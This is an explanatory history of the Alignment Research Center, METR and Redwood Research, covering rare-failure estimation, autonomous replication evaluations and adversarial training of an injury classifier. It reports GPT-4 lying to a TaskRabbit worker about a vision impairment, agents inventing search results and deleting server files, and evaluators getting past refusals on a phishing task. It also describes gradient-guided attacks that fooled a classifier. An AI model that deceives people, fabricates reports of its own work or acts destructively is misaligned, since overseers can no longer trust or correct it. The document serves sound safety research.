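ARC's other main application avoids the question of what counts as the same reason. It asks how often a model would do something catastrophic.

The obvious way to estimate how often a model fails is to run it many times and count the failures, but this works poorly when failures are very rare. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, a million random samples have a 99.9 percent chance of containing none. That result would be good evidence that the rate is below about three in a million, but it wouldn't show whether the rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. A model that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day at the first rate and about once every three years at the second. People looking for weaknesses can also make a rare input common by submitting it deliberately.

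In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating these probabilities on models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish word fragments and scraps of Python code. The rare event was a model choosing one particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

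Two of the methods used importance sampling, which favors the inputs most likely to cause the event and gives each one less weight to compensate. If a trigger phrase occurs in one input in a million and the sampler puts it in half of them, each hit counts as two millionths. The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers. The one closest to ARC's theory split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

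Both versions of importance sampling outperformed ARC's method, which outperformed a simpler extrapolation that hardly improved on guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still preferred to pursue methods like ARC's, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. Developers who train a model on such inputs are doing ordinary adversarial training, and they gain nothing when the inputs are too hard to find. For example, it is practically impossible to find an input that makes a hash function, which scrambles its input, give a chosen output, but anyone who treats the output as random can immediately estimate its probability. If estimating the probability of a failure did not require a search, developers could train a model to lower that estimate without ever seeing a failure.

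This is a reason to want such a method, but the experiment gave little evidence that one was near. The tasks were also very different from the failures that worry ARC. Each event was a single token, which developers could filter out, and the random text had none of the structure of real prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), by other researchers, proposes a new way to score estimates and a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities.

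### Competing with sampling

After these experiments, ARC returned to theory and to simpler networks. *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposed a standard for ARC's estimators, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every type of network should have an algorithm that, given a suitable explanation of a particular network, estimates that network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of parameters and need not be human-readable.

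ARC aims only to match sampling across all networks because some are nearly random and have little structure to exploit. It expects to do much better on trained networks. For example, a catastrophe might happen only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect a catastrophe, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

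The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it must never assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has seen. Suppose a simple argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs but keeps its estimate of 0 for all other inputs until it receives an argument that explains the pattern. This is sensible for a network that might behave well only when it detects a test, though it looks unreasonable for an ordinary one. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole.

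In 2025 ARC reported an algorithm that competes with sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. ARC supported this with experiments and a sketch of a proof. The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, the method that had produced negative values for squares in 2022. It works here because correlations among many variables at once matter little in a wide random network. ARC did not expect it to work on trained networks, because training can make those correlations important. For trained networks, ARC claimed only substantial progress on a narrow case, with one very wide hidden layer and only the second layer of weights trained.

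By 2026 ARC had extended its methods to a broader class of random problems. It also set up a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random perceptrons. ARC's mathematical results meet a clearer standard than anything in the ELK work, but a random network is untrained, so it has no learned structure to explain.

### Leadership and doubts about the programme

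In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Jacob Hilton, who had worked at OpenAI, led ARC while Christiano was away. Christiano announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*, a post from the second half of 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research. Christiano still spends one day a week at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARC was still small, and it was looking for a chief of staff to manage its one operations lead and run everything except the research. Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly over the following months.

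The main doubt about this work is whether it can scale to real networks. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano conceded that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks, one of which has 432 parameters. For larger networks, he hopes that a search similar to the gradient descent that trains the network can find the explanation with a similar amount of compute, so that people will not have to write it. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training does.

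Some networks may also be impossible to explain just by looking at them. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs, and a network is a program. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears, but it does not yet know how to record the structure. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

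A contributor to the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a critical series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, pointed out that even a good explanation has limited room and might leave out the dangerous part. A model's plan to deceive its developers may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so a search for the causes of good performance could miss it, along with thousands of harmless quirks that also contribute nothing. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organization now had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, but acknowledged that they might not be more comforting.

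Christiano raised the problem that an estimator could report the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, but would miss a takeover so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. To cover that case, ARC would have to refer to the actual diamond in the vault, as whatever causes the regular patterns that people observe, rather than to the observations. Christiano has some ideas about how to do this but calls them "far from a complete story". ARC has postponed this problem until it can explain networks at all.

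Others object that ARC's agenda is too ambitious. One reader of *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier overview, liked the ideas but wanted ARC to use them to test and improve the assumptions behind existing interpretability work instead of seeking a universal theory. Someone on ARC's side replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda so far.

Christiano defends the programme as a backup. He puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent, and thinks there would then be little time to invent new ones. He considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50 percent. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. These figures are personal judgements, and he was too optimistic in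 2021 about quick progress on ELK. The new approach is easier to check because ARC can test whether an estimator beats sampling on a trained network. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know during 2027, within six to twelve months of his return.

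## The Alignment Research Center's model evaluations and the split that created METR

While ARC's theorists looked for methods that would work on any future model, another group at ARC tested models that companies were about to release. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI, left OpenAI in summer 2022 and joined ARC. She recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), that the work began with conversations with Christiano, partly about what a good AI company should do. The work became ARC Evals, a project with a small team of employees and contractors. ARC Evals described itself on its website as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work, though Christiano and Holden Karnofsky advised it.

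ARC Evals held that a company should not decide alone whether to build or release an AI system that poses a significant risk of global catastrophe. In her early 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes said a company might build such a system because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the risk but expected a competitor to do something just as dangerous. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. It would also ease the competition, because companies could promise in advance to add certain protections once a model crossed a stated threshold, and each would have less to fear from rivals that had made the same promise.

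### Why ARC Evals tested for autonomous replication

Barnes's team chose autonomous replication as its threshold. A model would cross it if it could obtain money and computing power, use them to run more copies of itself, and keep people from shutting it down. Barnes argued that many plausible disasters involving the next few generations of models included this stage. She also expected it to come before rapid self-improvement, since a model that breaks a small program while editing it is not ready to redesign AI.

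A model can meet this threshold even if it cannot break out of its developer's computers, because someone might steal or leak it. But the test misses other dangers. A model might help someone design a biological weapon without being able to operate a computer by itself, or a chatbot might influence millions of users in the same direction. Barnes acknowledged both gaps and said her team lacked the staff to cover them.

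ARC Evals mostly tested what models could do and postponed the question of what they were inclined to do. Barnes said that current models were safe because they were incompetent, not because of refusals, which her team could usually get past. For example, her team asked text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's most capable public models at the time, to improve the program it was running in. The model sensibly had a copy of itself look for the relevant code. The copy's search found nothing, but it reported matches and wrote an invented summary of them. On other occasions the model deleted all the files on its own server.

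### The evaluation of GPT-4

OpenAI invited ARC to test GPT-4 as part of its red teaming, in which people look for harmful behaviour before a release. Anthropic gave ARC early access to its model Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the main account of the GPT-4 tests and includes the system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. ARC published its own account of both models, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, on 17 March 2023.

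ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 but not the version OpenAI released. It connected the model to a simple program that repeatedly prompted it for an action, carried out the action and returned the result. This let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

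ARC split this goal into smaller tasks. The model had to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, install an openly available language model on a new server, make sensible plans that accounted for its own weaknesses, hide its traces on the server, and hire people for simple jobs. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. The system card gives no success rates for the individual tasks. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published in June 2023, Barnes described a typical failure: the model could list the stages of a phishing campaign in detail, but it did them in the wrong order, sending a link to a website it had not yet built.

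The researchers often helped the model. It had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its browser and followed commands such as "click on this". Sometimes a researcher picked the most promising of several outputs, or corrected an invented fact to see whether the model would then succeed. OpenAI had not let ARC fine-tune the model, and Barnes's team used these corrections to estimate what fine-tuning might achieve. This is a reasonable way to look for an upper limit on a model's abilities, because a model that fails even with help would probably fail alone. A success with help is much weaker evidence of what the model could do by itself.

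### The worker and the CAPTCHA

The best-known part of the evaluation was one of these assisted tasks. GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Many readers thought the model had come up with the idea of hiring a person and had done so on its own, an impression that headlines such as Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* encouraged.

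*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, uses ARC's fuller notes to correct this story. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay by a layperson, adds details about the payment and the instructions. According to these sources, the work was divided as follows.

| Part of the episode | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the model hire a worker | Researchers |
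| Supplying the TaskRabbit login and a debit card with $250 on it | Researchers |
| Clicking links and entering text on the website | A researcher acting for the model |
| Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered the worker | Researchers |
| Deciding to hide that it was a robot | GPT-4 |
| Inventing the vision impairment | GPT-4 |

The accounts differ on what the worker had to do. In OpenAI's version, the worker had to solve a CAPTCHA. According to the essay, ARC had told the model to get someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for customers, and send back the login. GPT-4's reply to the worker fits the essay better, because the model ended by saying it needed "the 2captcha service".

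The episode showed that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie that nobody had suggested when the truth might have got in the way of its task, which was worth knowing in 2023. Dharna and colleagues still think it proved that GPT-4 was competent at social manipulation, but that is a lot to conclude from one exchange. The exchange also doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have found the website, opened an account, paid the worker and carried on without help.

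### What the tests could not rule out

OpenAI called the results preliminary. The released version of GPT-4 could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions ARC tested, which had been held back by their limits in both areas. ARC would have to test the released version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge that model reliably.

The tests also came later than Barnes wanted, after GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. She thought a company should have to pass an evaluation before it trained a much larger model, because using a dangerous model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it. She also wanted companies to enlarge their models in fairly small steps and check each one, instead of using a hundred times more computation at once.

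ARC Evals described its methods much more fully in its first public research report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a set of files. The hardest included phishing a real student, who had agreed to take part, and retraining a language model to handle longer texts. The researchers chose tasks that they thought any model capable of replicating itself could mostly do, so failure on most of them would show that an agent was well below that threshold.

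The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, one agent took more than a hundred actions, researched a different person who had the same name as the student, and wrote an email based on that person's work. It also refused to continue ten times. Each time, an overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", which usually got the agent to continue.

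Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these four agents were far from being able to replicate. They did not extend this conclusion to the underlying models, because someone could build a better agent on the same model or fine-tune the model for such tasks. They also warned that their tests gave little assurance about a next generation of models trained with a hundred times more computation, unless someone tested those models during training.

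Companies soon ran similar tests of autonomy themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o completed none of 100 attempts at OpenAI's own replication tasks and none of 10 attempts at machine learning tasks from Barnes's group. However, a company that tests its own model also decides how much effort to put into the tests and what to publish.

### Independence from the companies

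Barnes's group had the same problem. It tested unreleased models only when companies offered access, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and then had to ask permission to publish. A company that disliked the results could withhold permission or refuse access to its next model.

Critics also questioned Barnes's ties to OpenAI. When she left, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. She also owned OpenAI shares. Barnes told AXRP that she had not understood the agreement to forbid true and reasonable statements, and that it made little difference because confidentiality already covered most of what she knew. She had pledged to donate 80 percent of the shares and had sold all of them by the end of 2023. She did not give exact dates, so it is unclear whether she still owned any when ARC tested GPT-4.

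In 2024 another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that people wrongly believed Barnes's group carried out independent evaluations of companies. Barnes largely agreed. She called the work on GPT-4 and Claude research collaborations rather than audits, and said that nobody should count on her group to report a company's misconduct. That would require a right of access and permission to publish, and she knew of no organization that had both. She also wrote that the group had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. The misunderstanding was easy to make because the group had said on its old ARC Evals website that it partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI "to evaluate their AI systems" and might one day certify companies.

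Her candid answer concedes the main point, that companies still decided in 2024 what outsiders could see. The organization was founded on the idea that a company should not be the only judge of its own dangerous models.

### The separation and responsible scaling policies

In September 2023 ARC announced that ARC Evals would become a separate nonprofit, and in December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR described the move as the end of an "incubation period" at ARC. The two groups had little reason to stay together, since ARC's theorists needed only a small team, while Barnes needed engineers, a large collection of tasks and confidential relationships with companies. Barnes later became METR's head of research.

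METR separated from the Alignment Research Center as companies began to adopt the kind of promise Barnes had described in her talk. A responsible scaling policy commits a company to add stated protections when its models reach certain capabilities, and to stop building more powerful ones if it can't add them. METR helped develop the idea, pressed companies to adopt it and commented on their drafts. Barnes was more involved with Anthropic's policy than with the others. This work took up about 10 percent of METR's staff in 2024, and Chris Painter did most of it.

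At first METR hoped to write one set of rules specifying which protections each level of capability required. This was too difficult because companies differed in what they could easily do. Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting sensitive data, while OpenAI would have had to build them. Rules that allowed for these differences became very complicated, and simple rules were far stricter than necessary. METR therefore encouraged each company to set its own limits and hoped that public pressure would tighten them over time. This made the policies easier to adopt but left companies free to write vague ones. Barnes thought Anthropic had made fairly clear commitments to stop, while OpenAI's section on security read more like a promise to have good security than to halt without it.

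### Time horizons

By 2024 Barnes also wanted a better scale for comparing models. If one model fails a replication test at the fourth step and the next fails at the tenth, both are recorded as failures, so the results don't show how quickly models are approaching success.

METR's answer was the time horizon, which it introduced in 2025. METR has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's estimated chance of success is

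1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7. The model then succeeds on about 80 percent of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and on about 20 percent of those that take four hours. A time horizon of 60 minutes therefore does not mean that a model can reliably do an hour's work, or that it works for an hour.

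The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The last two values come from METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as of May 2026.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
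| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 is below that limit, but METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. In June, it cautioned that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

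The limit exists because METR needs to see a model fail. If a model solves nearly all the eight-hour tasks and the collection has only a few longer ones, METR has almost no data near the task length at which the model's success rate drops to one half. One or two extra successes could then move the estimate by many hours. To raise the limit, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people several days each, and would have to pay people to do them.

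ARC Evals started with the argument that a developer could call its model safe if the model failed at basic steps towards replication. That argument no longer works for the strongest models, which mostly pass such tests. ARC Evals had expected this and said that developers would then need another argument for safety. METR has since begun to examine such arguments. In October 2025 and March 2026, it published reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The second review was about Claude Opus 4.6.

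## Redwood Research and the injury classifier project

For its first project, Redwood Research tried to build a system that would never do one particular bad thing, whatever text anyone gave it.

Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito founded Redwood in Berkeley in 2021. Thomas was chief executive, Shlegeris ran the technical work, and Zito ran operations and wrote software. Thomas sat on the board with Christiano and Karnofsky. Redwood had ten staff by October 2021, when the founders took questions from the public in Shlegeris's *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021).

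### Rehearsing on present models

Shlegeris described Redwood's work as applied alignment research, which meant taking methods that theorists had proposed and finding out how to make them work. Redwood did not plan to do much theory itself, but Shlegeris thought that methods he could trust would probably require more theoretical progress, and he expected to collaborate with theorists elsewhere.

In Shlegeris's simple model, a company uses an alignment method if the pressure to do so from its leaders, staff, investors, regulators and customers is greater than the inconvenience. A method can be inconvenient even if it barely reduces performance. For example, he thought machine learning researchers disliked working with human labellers and so underused methods that needed them. Redwood wanted to reduce the inconvenience by trying methods out "in miniature" on current models. A company that later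 needed a method would then find most of the practical problems solved, and could hire people who had used it. If theorists announced a complete solution, Shlegeris would want applied researchers to try it on the most capable models available, fix whatever broke, and repeat this every year, like a fire drill.

Thomas explained why this needed a separate organization. He guessed that about 100 people in the world worked on alignment because they feared an existential catastrophe, and he thought many institutions would struggle to keep them working on the central problems. He admitted that companies had advantages, including the newest models and close contact with leading researchers.

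One participant asked the founders to imagine that it was 2027 and Redwood had achieved nothing useful. Shlegeris answered that Redwood might have run its projects badly, run them well and failed anyway, or succeeded at projects that turned out not to matter because it had misunderstood the alignment problem. He thought this last possibility was a big risk. He was unsure whether a well-run project with a null result counted as a failure, but thought the word fitted best if the reason had been "knowable ahead of time". Redwood's critics later argued that its first project had failed for a reason that was knowable ahead of time.

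### Why average performance was the wrong target

Christiano proposed the project. Redwood assumed that people can recognize a bad output when they examine it, which set aside the problem behind ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge. Redwood focused instead on the problem that nobody can examine every output.

Suppose labellers can check 50,000 outputs during training and the finished system then produces 100 million. A system that fails once in 100,000 outputs will probably get through the check without a failure, and will then fail about 1,000 times in use. That may be acceptable for a program that recommends films, but not if one failure means that an AI copies itself out of its developer's control. Ordinary training does little to prevent such failures, because it reduces the average error, and a mistake that rare hardly affects the average even when it appears in the training data.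 *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "high-stakes reliability" for the goal of avoiding even one catastrophic failure.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the AXRP podcast, that a deceptive model could behave well until its input showed that training was over. If it couldn't tell, it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but almost certainly would at some point in use. Redwood therefore measured both how often its system failed on ordinary text and how hard it was for people to deliberately make it fail.

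The project used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail, add them to the training data, and repeat. Shlegeris did not expect this version, which relied on human ingenuity, to work on models more capable than people. He thought researchers should learn how well the simple version worked before trying more advanced ones, much as OpenAI had first trained models on plain human preferences.

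### Stories without injuries

Redwood began work in August 2021. It wanted a task simple enough that people without special training could spot failures and a small model could do well. The system would read three sentences of a story and write a fourth that did not introduce an injury.

The labellers still needed a long rulebook. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and to have begun by the end of the new sentence. Illness and death counted, but damage to robots did not. If the first three sentences already mentioned an injury, the new sentence broke the rule only if it revealed that the injury was worse than a reader would have expected. The stories came from a fan fiction archive, so labellers also had to ask about vampires, who are undead but quite human, and the Terminator, who is partly a robot.

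The system had a generator and a classifier. The generator was GPT-Neo, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood fine-tuned on the archive. Redwood accidentally used only the first files in alphabetical order, so the model strongly tended to write about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. The classifier, a smaller model with 304 million parameters, read all four sentences and scored from 0 to 1 how likely the last one was to contain a new injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

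To train the first classifier, Redwood collected 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences from a story and a fourth from the generator. Few passages in stories are violent, so the researchers used simple rules to find those more likely to involve injuries. For example, "sliced" near "sword" suggested an injury, unless "bread" also appeared. About 10 percent of the resulting snippets contained an injury. When a labeller was unsure, the researchers trained the classifier to treat the snippet as injurious.

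A low threshold makes such a system safer but could make the stories worse, so Ziegler and colleagues had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that people would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. The final classifier rejected any sentence it scored above 0.0018. This threw away about a quarter of the harmless sentences, yet people still preferred the filtered version 49.4 percent of the time.

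This result was useful, but it depends on the task. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so making the generator try again lowers quality only slightly. Ziegler expected quality to fall more on tasks with fewer good answers.

### How people attacked the classifier

Redwood trained the classifier on three kinds of attack in turn. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets from scratch on a website that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they thought it described an injury. This added 1,492 examples to the training data. The researchers then had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful attacks, kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and paid people to label them, which added 12,514 more examples.

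For the last round, Redwood built a rewriting tool. It showed a contractor a snippet that already contained an injury and highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. A language model represents each word or fragment as a list of numbers. If eᵢ is the list for the i-th fragment and f is the classifier's output, the tool calculated

sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖,

which is large when a small change to that fragment would change the output a lot. The contractor could click on a fragment to see replacements suggested by another language model, sorted by how far each would lower the score. For example, someone might replace "knife" with a word that the classifier associated less with violence, check that the sentence still described a stabbing, and then move on to the next word. This round added 4,904 examples.

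A program could not do the whole job because it could not reliably check that the sentence still described an injury. If Redwood had had a model that could, it would have used it as the classifier. The researchers tried to train a language model to write attacks, but it produced many similar snippets, often harmless ones that a classifier had wrongly rejected rather than injuries it had missed.

### What training changed

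Redwood compared four classifiers, each trained on one more kind of attack than the one before. It gave all of them the same number of snippets, so that the later ones would not do better simply because they had more data. The table compares the first and the last, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
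| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5 percent | 24.5 percent |
| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 3.0 in 100,000 (0–7.0) | 2.2 in 100,000 (0–5.6) |

Training roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks people had written against earlier classifiers, while attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

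The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst of the ten against the first classifier was a conversation revealing that a character had lost a hand. The worst of the ten against the last classifier was set in the afterlife, where a woman sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. This is weak evidence because it rests on one person's judgement of forty snippets.

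Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. About 2.4 percent of the generator's unfiltered sentences contained an injury, and the filter reduced this by a factor of roughly a thousand. The first classifier had already achieved nearly all of this reduction with its low threshold, before it was trained on any adversarial examples.

When Redwood announced these results in May 2022, one reader commented that he had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. A Redwood researcher replied that the team had made more progress on attack than on defence.

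### Measuring very rare failures

Even a much better classifier would have been hard to recognize from random tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each sample. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples falls to 5 percent when np = ln 20, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n samples can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To claim a rate below one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 samples without a failure. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets would cost about $10,000, so this test would cost about $100,000. A single failure would raise the required sample to about 470,000.

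The final classifier missed two injuries in Redwood's random test of 100,033 snippets, which gives an upper limit of about 6 misses per 100,000 snippets. With no misses, the limit would have been about 3 per 100,000. The four classifiers each missed two or three injuries, a difference that could easily be chance.

The test also had to allow for how the filter works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier accepts 80 percent of the generator's sentences after a quiet scene but only 5 percent after the start of a sword fight. The system will then try about 20 sentences on average for the fight, and the classifier could make a mistake on any of them. A plain count of mistakes in random snippets gives such prompts too little weight. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by generating 100 more sentences for each prompt x and measuring the share a(x) that the classifier accepted.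 They then weighted each accepted snippet by

w(x) = 1 / a(x),

so that a snippet from the sword fight counted 20 times and one from the quiet scene 1.25 times. This produced the estimates in the last row of the table. The researchers warned that the true uncertainty was probably larger than the intervals suggest, because missing one or two heavily weighted failures would have made the estimates much too low.

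Redwood calculated that a contractor with the tool could find a failure of the first classifier for about $8, compared with about $10,000 by random sampling. Most of this saving came from searching deliberately rather than from the tool, since contractors without it needed only seven minutes longer. A successful attack shows that failures exist, but knowing that contractors take 26 minutes to find one is little help in estimating how often the system would encounter a failure when nobody is attacking it.

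### Redwood's own verdict

In August 2022 Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The next month he gave a harsher assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022). Redwood had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never wrote about an injury, but it "fell well short of that target". The system still failed on random samples, and adversarial training had not lowered that failure rate or removed the worst failures. Redwood also regretted that the tone of its May announcement had given a misleading impression of success, and added a note saying so.

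Thomas had shown how bad the remaining failures could be by spending about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a snippet in which a couple enjoy a garden, then the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly while snapping out a meaningless list of patrol vehicles and secret movements. The final classifier gave this a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury, well below its threshold. A reader found that GPT-3 could identify the death if he had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising because he had built the example to fool a different model, and that the important question was how easily someone could fool a given model with the same tool.

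Ziegler thought Redwood had caused much of the problem itself. It had told contractors to get the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. In one, a character's remark to her companion vaguely implies that he had cut somebody's throat the day before. A classifier trained on such hints may learn little about exploding eyes. Redwood had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. More frequent updates would have forced them to find new ones.

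The measured improvement may also have been partly an illusion. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize text from the rewriting tool and flag it more readily, without becoming much better at recognizing injuries. He expected this problem to persist with far more advanced systems, because a model that can tell an attack from ordinary use can learn to behave well only under attack. The classifier was also too small to learn much from some 6,000 examples. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99 percent of a held-out set of rewritten snippets as harmless, although most described injuries.

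Ziegler's most important criticism was of the task. The classifier failed when it did not understand that someone had been hurt, so a larger model would have done better without being any better aligned. The catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as a model breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false reports, would take skill. A model can avoid those by not attempting them, which gave Redwood some hope that they would be easier to train away. Ziegler wished the team had counted only vividly described injuries and had trained the generator itself, so that a model would need some competence to fail. Christiano had seen the same weakness during the project. He noted that the classifier failed by mistake instead of waiting for a chance to do harm, but he thought this made the project perhaps half as useful rather than a hundredth as useful.

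Redwood had shown only that a team making many mistakes could not easily get high reliability from adversarial training, so it did not claim to have shown that the method cannot work.

### Whether the failure was foreseeable

In March 2023, a group of anonymous critics called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, and the best known system still misclassified more than half of the pictures in a standard test after an attacker made barely visible changes to them. Redwood had chosen a harder problem, because its attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought that reading the literature more thoroughly and talking to specialists would have saved considerable time and money, or might have given the team a new idea to test. They connected this with Redwood's lack of senior machine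 learning researchers.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that one could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project after it had failed. He said people had told him that several of his own most successful projects would predictably fail. He also said a random machine learning researcher would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but that he himself would not have avoided it for that reason. The critics then said they had meant to object only to the lack of a new approach, not to the choice of problem.

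Steinhardt faulted how Redwood carried out the project. It had taken on two hard things at once, unlimited attacks and a definition of failure that only people could apply, when it cared mainly about the attacks. He thought it should have started with the simplest case. After the paper, Redwood, advised by Steinhardt, moved to simple tasks that a program could check, but gave up after several months of slow progress. He thought the team should have been able to decide to stop after one or two months. Part of the delay came from not knowing the literature, and at one point the team spent a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem in a different form.

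Thomas agreed with another commenter that image classifiers were the wrong comparison. The closest earlier work, chiefly Dynabench and Adversarial NLI, collected text that people had written to fool language models. He had tried a Dynabench model that judged whether a text was positive or negative, and it seemed to him much easier to fool than Redwood's classifier. This impression was informal, but it suggests that Redwood had done reasonably well by the standards of its field.

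The critics were right that complete robustness was very unlikely given the history of the field. But it was still unclear whether people with good tools could make failures much rarer in a simple task with a very cautious threshold, and that was worth finding out. Some of the failure still counts against Redwood by Shlegeris's own test of what was "knowable ahead of time", because the team could have noticed early that contractors were writing borderline cases and that its classifier was too small to learn from them.

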